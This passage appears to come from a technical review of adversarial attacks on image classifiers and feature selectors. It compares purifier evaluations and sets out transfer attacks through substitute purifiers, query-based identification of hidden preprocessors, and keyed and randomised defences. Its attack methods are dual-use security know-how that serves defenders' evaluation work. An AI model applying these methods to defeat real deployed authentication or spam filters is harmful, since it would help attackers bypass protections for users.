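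After MEFA makes an altered image, it saves the image and scores it separately by running it through the purifier again with new noise and averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 draws. In three trials on the same 60 images, scores ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with a single draw and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50 draws.

Du and colleagues found that poor scoring can also make a defence look weaker than it is. When a defence is random, some tests count an attack as successful if a single noise draw produces a mistake, even if the same image would not usually fool the system. DiffAttack's designers had reported that their attack reduced one diffusion purifier's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and scored its images over 50 fresh draws, accuracy was 61.57%.

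The table lists the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the others.

| Test | Gradient | Scoring rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | one draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | shortcut with fewer steps | one draw, mean of five runs | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact, corrected | correct in all ten draws | 17.19% |
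| Kassis and colleagues | exact, corrected | majority of ten draws | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | one draw | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | average of 50 draws | 42.75% |

When the system combines several draws, two groups using separate software get about 40%, and the difference between their results is within sampling error. For single-draw scoring, the figure has stayed near 46% since 2023. Both figures are probably close to the lowest that gradient attacks can reach within this budget, though a better attack could still lower them.

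The appropriate rule depends on how people use the system. Someone sending spam can try the same message repeatedly, so an operator who purifies each message once should care about the all-ten rule. A login system may lock an account after a few failures, which limits repeated attempts. An operator can also adopt majority voting, but this requires more computing. Nie and colleagues measured 10.56 seconds to purify a small image once, so ten purifications in sequence would take nearly two minutes.

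The result also depends on how the test limits changes to the image. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, and limited those changes by a measure of visible similarity instead of 8/255 per pixel. The attack cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with majority voting over 128 draws.

Recent evaluations vary in how closely they follow this advice. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 noise draws because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. The attack on shopping-agent purifiers averaged only two draws per step, although Kassis and colleagues found that gradients kept getting steadier up to about 64 draws. Hoang and colleagues used BPDA against their own purifier. BPDA had left DiffPure above 80%, so the gaps they measured could be much too small.

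### Attacking a hard choice

A selector also makes the attack harder, because the gradient carries no information about how to change a hard choice of features. The selection may also switch during the attack, which is why the informed attack did worse than the uninformed one at high $K$ in Marzi and colleagues' digit experiment.

For a small selector, the attacker can avoid the problem by considering each possible selection separately. Suppose the selector gives feature $i$ a score $a_i(x')$ and keeps the highest-scoring ones, as the login selector does. For a chosen mask $m$, the attacker solves

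$$\max_{x'\in B(x)} L\big(f(m\odot x'),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{i:\,m_i=1} a_i(x') \;>\; \max_{j:\,m_j=0} a_j(x').$$

The constraint requires the real selector to choose $m$ when given the altered input. The scores come from an ordinary neural network, so they have useful gradients even though the final choice does not. The attacker repeats the search for every mask and submits the best result. With ten movements, there are 45 possible masks if the selector keeps two and 252 if it keeps five, so the number of searches is manageable. The search could still stall, but no longer because of the selector's hard choice.

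Most image selectors have too many possible selections to enumerate. There are more than $10^{32}$ ways to keep 16 of 784 coefficients, for example, so an attacker has to recalculate the selection during the attack or use a smooth approximation. A tester should also try attacks that need no gradient. These work by changing the input by a noticeable amount and measuring the result, so they can detect a jump that the gradient misses. However, Boytsov and colleagues' results suggest that they are unreliable if the system is random.

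In MEFA, Du and colleagues tested a purifier that cleans an image by repeatedly following the gradient of another network. To attack it, they needed the gradient of that gradient, but the network was made of straight-line pieces, so this second gradient was zero almost everywhere. They trained a version with smooth curves in place of the sharp corners. BPDA left the smooth version at 49.80% accuracy, similar to the 53.5% they measured for the original, but an attack using exact gradients cut it to 6.08%.

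The 6.08% score is for the smooth version. A tester who trains a smooth copy of a selector would need to run the resulting attacks on the real selector before drawing conclusions about it. If the attacks also succeed on the real selector, its hard choice was only making them more difficult to find.

### What a certified bound would add

A score under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A certified bound is a lower bound, backed by a mathematical proof:

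$$R_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; R_{\text{true}} \;\le\; R_{\text{measured under attack}}$$

The proof covers every permitted change to the input, so the certified bound holds whatever the attacker knows. The gap between the scores for the two attackers therefore cannot exceed the classifier-only score minus the certified bound. If those two figures are close, a better attack could change the full-knowledge result only slightly.

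Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain such a bound. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p > \tfrac12$, no change with a Euclidean length below

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed distance is 0.32, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

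This falls far short of the budget in the DiffPure tests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving each by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$. Kassis and colleagues note that researchers have certified diffusion purifiers, but only for small Euclidean changes and with thousands of noise draws per input.

An attacker may also exceed the certified distance without making the change easy to see. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack", which does this and makes the system certify the wrong answer.

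A guarantee would be easier to obtain for the login system, because the attacker may replace only one movement. Suppose ten small classifiers each examined a different movement, and the system rejected an attempt when at least six voted against it. One forged movement could change only one vote. If seven classifiers would reject the attacker's own movements, at least six would still reject the attempt after any forgery, even if the attacker knew every weight. Each classifier would have much less information than the present authenticator, so the system would probably make more mistakes on ordinary logins.

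## Whether the selector can be kept hidden

Without a proof of that kind, an operator who quotes a classifier-only score is relying on attackers not knowing the selector. Even if nothing leaks, an attacker might build a similar selector and practise on it, or work out what the real one does from the system's outputs, and the score could then stop applying.

### Practising on a substitute

*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) tests a leaked preprocessor and a copied one separately. In the second test, the attacker trains a similar preprocessor, puts it in front of the known classifier and attacks the pair.

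*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an attack on such a pair carries over to other image purifiers. The attacker had the classifier, a standard network for photographs, but could neither inspect the hidden purifier nor submit images to it. As a substitute, the attacker mainly used DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier that removes noise in three steps. The attacker ran PGD through DDIM and the classifier together, changing each pixel by at most 4/255, which took 2.3 minutes per image. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack fooled the system.

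| Hidden purifier | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through DDIM | Attack through an averaging filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 32.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4 | 82.2 | 35.8 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 | 7.4 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 | 44.4 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 69.6 | 9.8 |
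| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

Across the eight purifiers, attacks on the classifier alone succeeded 16% of the time on average, while attacks through DDIM succeeded 79% of the time. The study's average of 80.4% for DDIM attacks also includes the classifier with no purifier. In a classifier-only test, DiffPure would have shown 94% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 36% against an attacker who had no access to DiffPure but had developed the attack on DDIM.

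Direct attacks on the two simple filters always succeeded, so hiding the filters protected only 4% to 6% of the images against an attacker using DDIM. Wang and colleagues did not attack the diffusion purifiers directly, so it is unknown how much hiding those would still help.

Their explanation for the transfer is that every purifier has to remove small disturbances and keep the details that the classifier needs, so different purifiers tend to preserve the same parts of an image. An attack that works through those parts survives all of them. To check this, they made small random changes to images and mapped where each purifier's output still depended on the change. The maps were similar for every pair of purifiers, and the stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive places. This would also explain why the averaging filter was a poor substitute for DiffPure. An attack built on the filter relies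 partly on changes that the filter lets through but a diffusion purifier erases.

The shared classifier can't be the whole explanation, because attacks through the averaging filter used the same classifier and rarely fooled DiffPure. But the maps show only a correlation, and DDIM closely matched some of its targets. It used the same noise-level setting as four of the five diffusion purifiers, though transfer to the fifth, MimicDiffusion, was also high.

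The same reasoning probably applies to feature selectors, since training two selectors for the same task tends to favour the same features. Qin and colleagues' two login selectors apparently often kept the same features, and a third selector trained by an attacker might well keep them too.

An attacker may not need a close copy of the selector. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) studied systems that use one program to locate a face and another to recognise it. Transforming the image in various ways while building the attack made it work better against every unfamiliar face detector, but slightly worse when the attacker had guessed the right detector.

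### Learning from the system's answers

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studies attackers who can only submit inputs and see the label that comes back. These attackers have no weights, so they know less than the classifier-only attacker. The table gives the average Euclidean size of the change one such attack needed to cause a mistake, so a larger number is better for the defender. With no preprocessor, the change averaged 3.6.

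| Preprocessor | Unknown to the attacker | Known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Resizing, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural-network compression | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| Neural-network denoising | 24.4 | 10.5 |

An unknown bilinear resize made the attack seven times less effective. Many different large images shrink to the same small one, so many of the attacker's queries produced no new information. In one series of tests, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attacker never caught up with the informed one. But once the attacker knew about the JPEG stage, the system was easier to fool than the classifier alone.

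An attacker can use some queries to identify the preprocessor. Sitawarin and colleagues did so by checking a list of candidates against the system's outputs. They tested this on publicly hosted image classifiers whose settings they could look up afterwards. Finding a common resizing setting took 49 queries on average, a cropping setting 52 and a JPEG quality level 70. When the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, the average was 632. The attacker only has to do this once and can reuse the result in every later attack.

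The method works only if the right preprocessor is on the list, and nobody could list every possible set of weights for a trained selector. But an attacker may only need to know which features the selector keeps. A login selector that keeps two movements out of ten has 45 possible pairs. Each accept-or-reject answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so identifying the pair takes at least six answers. It would take more in practice, because forgeries by hand are inconsistent and the selector may choose different pairs for different attempts. Still, having so few possible pairs is a weakness, and keeping the weights secret doesn't fix it.

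Nasr and colleagues found a similar problem with the selector in Magika, Gmail's file classifier. An attacker who knew how it picks bytes, but not their exact positions, could narrow the positions down by sending test files. This reduced the number of substitute models the attacker had to train.

### Keeping only a key secret

Defenders can publish how the selector works but make its behaviour depend on a secret key or a fresh random choice. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a keyed defence against an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the system's outputs, but doesn't have the key.

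This meets Kerckhoffs's demand that a system survive the capture of its equipment. He also wanted keys that are easy to change, which is harder here. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), which describes a detector that monitors a network's internal activity, suggests changing the key after an attack so that the detector checks for something else. But in the Gmail defence, the classifier learns from files scrambled with one key, so a new key requires a newly trained classifier. A fresh random choice avoids this problem because there is no long-term secret to replace.

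An attacker who knows the method but not the choice can look for an input that works against many possible choices. If the system uses selector $s_k$ with probability $p_k$, the quantity to maximise is

$$q(x') = \sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(s_k(x'))\neq y\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the input causes a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a fixed key, $q$ is the chance that the system happens to use a key against which $x'$ works, and submitting the same input again doesn't help. With a fresh choice each time, $q$ is the chance of success on every attempt, so repeated attempts help, as they do against random purifiers.

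If the login system kept two movements at random for each attempt, a single forged movement would have a one-in-five chance of reaching the authenticator on each attempt, and a 67% chance ($1-0.8^5$) of reaching it at least once in five attempts. The system would also lose the benefit of choosing movements that are informative and hard to imitate.

### Tests of keyed defences

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tested three ways of scrambling an image in small blocks before classifying it. A block of four by four pixels has 48 colour values. One method shuffles them, another inverts half of them, and the third encrypts half of them. The secret key determines the shuffled order or which half is changed. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.45% to between 91.84% and 93.41%. The table shows how often attacks with a budget of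 8/255 succeeded.

| Attack | Shuffling | Inverting | Encrypting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without the key | 3.30% | 4.64% | 1.96% |
| PGD averaged over 30 guessed keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| Attack on a substitute with another key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |
| Key search using the classifier's weights | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |

Averaging achieved little, probably because different keys scramble an image so differently that their gradients have almost nothing in common. JPEG compression is far easier to prepare for because an image looks much the same at different quality levels.

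The key search used the classifier's accuracy to judge whether each change to the guessed key was an improvement. A classifier may start to recognise images when most of the key is correct, whereas a good cipher gives no sign that a guess is nearly right. The inverting and encrypting methods each have about $3\times10^{13}$ possible keys, but only the encrypting method withstood the search, so the number of keys is a poor measure of security. The search also needed the classifier's weights, which the classifier-only attacker has by definition.

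Query attacks do not need the key, because they submit images to the complete system, which applies the key itself. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested a keyed classifier on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 93.78% under a gradient attack made without the key, but 0.43% under Square, the random-search attack. Nasr and colleagues likewise accept that an attacker who can make many queries could bypass their keyed defence for Gmail.

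They are also cautious about using it for other tasks. File types differ so much that a classifier can still tell them apart after one round of scrambling, but more rounds reduced accuracy considerably. If the differences between classes were subtler, even one round might reduce accuracy too much.

### Tests of random choice

To resist query attacks, Iijima and colleagues trained four networks with different keys. For each image, the system picked three or all four of them at random and averaged their outputs. Accuracy against the Square attack was 76.50%, compared with 1.54% when the system always used all four.

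That increase probably overstates the benefit. Boytsov and colleagues found that Square performs poorly against random systems in general. This system has only five possible combinations of networks, so an attacker could average out much of the randomness by submitting each image several times, though this would take more queries. The system also scored higher than the leading entries on RobustBench, but those entries had no secret key to protect them from gradient attacks.

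An earlier study, *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023), measured what happens when some of the four keys leak.

| Keys known to the attacker | Attack success, all networks used | Attack success, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 2.24% | 2.73% |
| 2 | 97.25% | 71.74% |
| 4 | 100.00% | 99.90% |

Leaking one key did little harm, but leaking two removed most of the protection. Storing all four keys together would therefore defeat much of the purpose of having four.

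Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, rely on fresh random numbers and give the attacker everything else. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle to reject tests in which the attacker doesn't know the defence. Their preprocessors compress an image and then rescale or distort it at random. They report that attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA combined with averaging over random draws.

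This evidence is weaker than it appears. The tests used only attacks that aim for one particular wrong label, which are harder than attacks that accept any mistake. The preprocessors were also deliberately designed to be poorly approximated by the identity function, which BPDA is assumed to use as its substitute. An attacker could try a better substitute.

*Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal, 2021) proposes choosing at random from several defences. Each of its defences fails against an attacker who knows it is in use, but an attack designed for one is much weaker against another. The paper suggests judging a defence partly by how much an attack designed for it weakens when the system uses a different one.

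The purifiers that Wang and colleagues tested would do badly by that measure. A system that picked one of the eight at random for each image would misclassify 79% of the images altered with DDIM. The two findings are compatible, because an attack designed for one defence may fail against others even if an attack designed with a better substitute would work against them all.

### When an operator can rely on secrecy

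An operator needs to know how many answers an attacker can collect before someone notices. A login system that locks an account after five failures allows far fewer than the 49 queries that identified a common resizing setting. The limit helps less if many accounts share one selector, because an attacker can spread the queries among them. Email scanners are more exposed because anyone can send files to their own address. With Google's permission, Nasr and colleagues sent several samples through Gmail and found that its behaviour matched that of the public version of Magika.

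Keeping the selector hidden depends more on how many selectors would work well and behave differently than on how many are possible. The operator can estimate this by training the selector several times on different data and comparing which features each version keeps. If the versions mostly keep the same features, an attacker's own version probably will too, and replacing the selector after a leak may achieve nothing.

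Where the versions do differ, the harm from a leak depends on how long the operator takes to notice it and deploy a replacement. If noticing takes 60 days and replacement another 30, the two-movement login system would reject about 38% of informed attacks during those 90 days, instead of the 72% it rejects when attackers don't know the selector. If retraining the selector also means retraining the classifier, the delay could be longer.

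A transfer test gives the most direct evidence. The operator gives a team the classifier and whatever an outsider could learn about the selector. The team builds substitutes for the selector and uses them to design attacks, which the operator runs on the real system. The result depends heavily on the substitute. An operator who tested DiffPure with only the averaging filter would have measured 7.4% attack success and missed the 63.6% achieved with DDIM. The team should try several substitutes, including the strongest public ones, and the operator should plan for the highest success rate they find.
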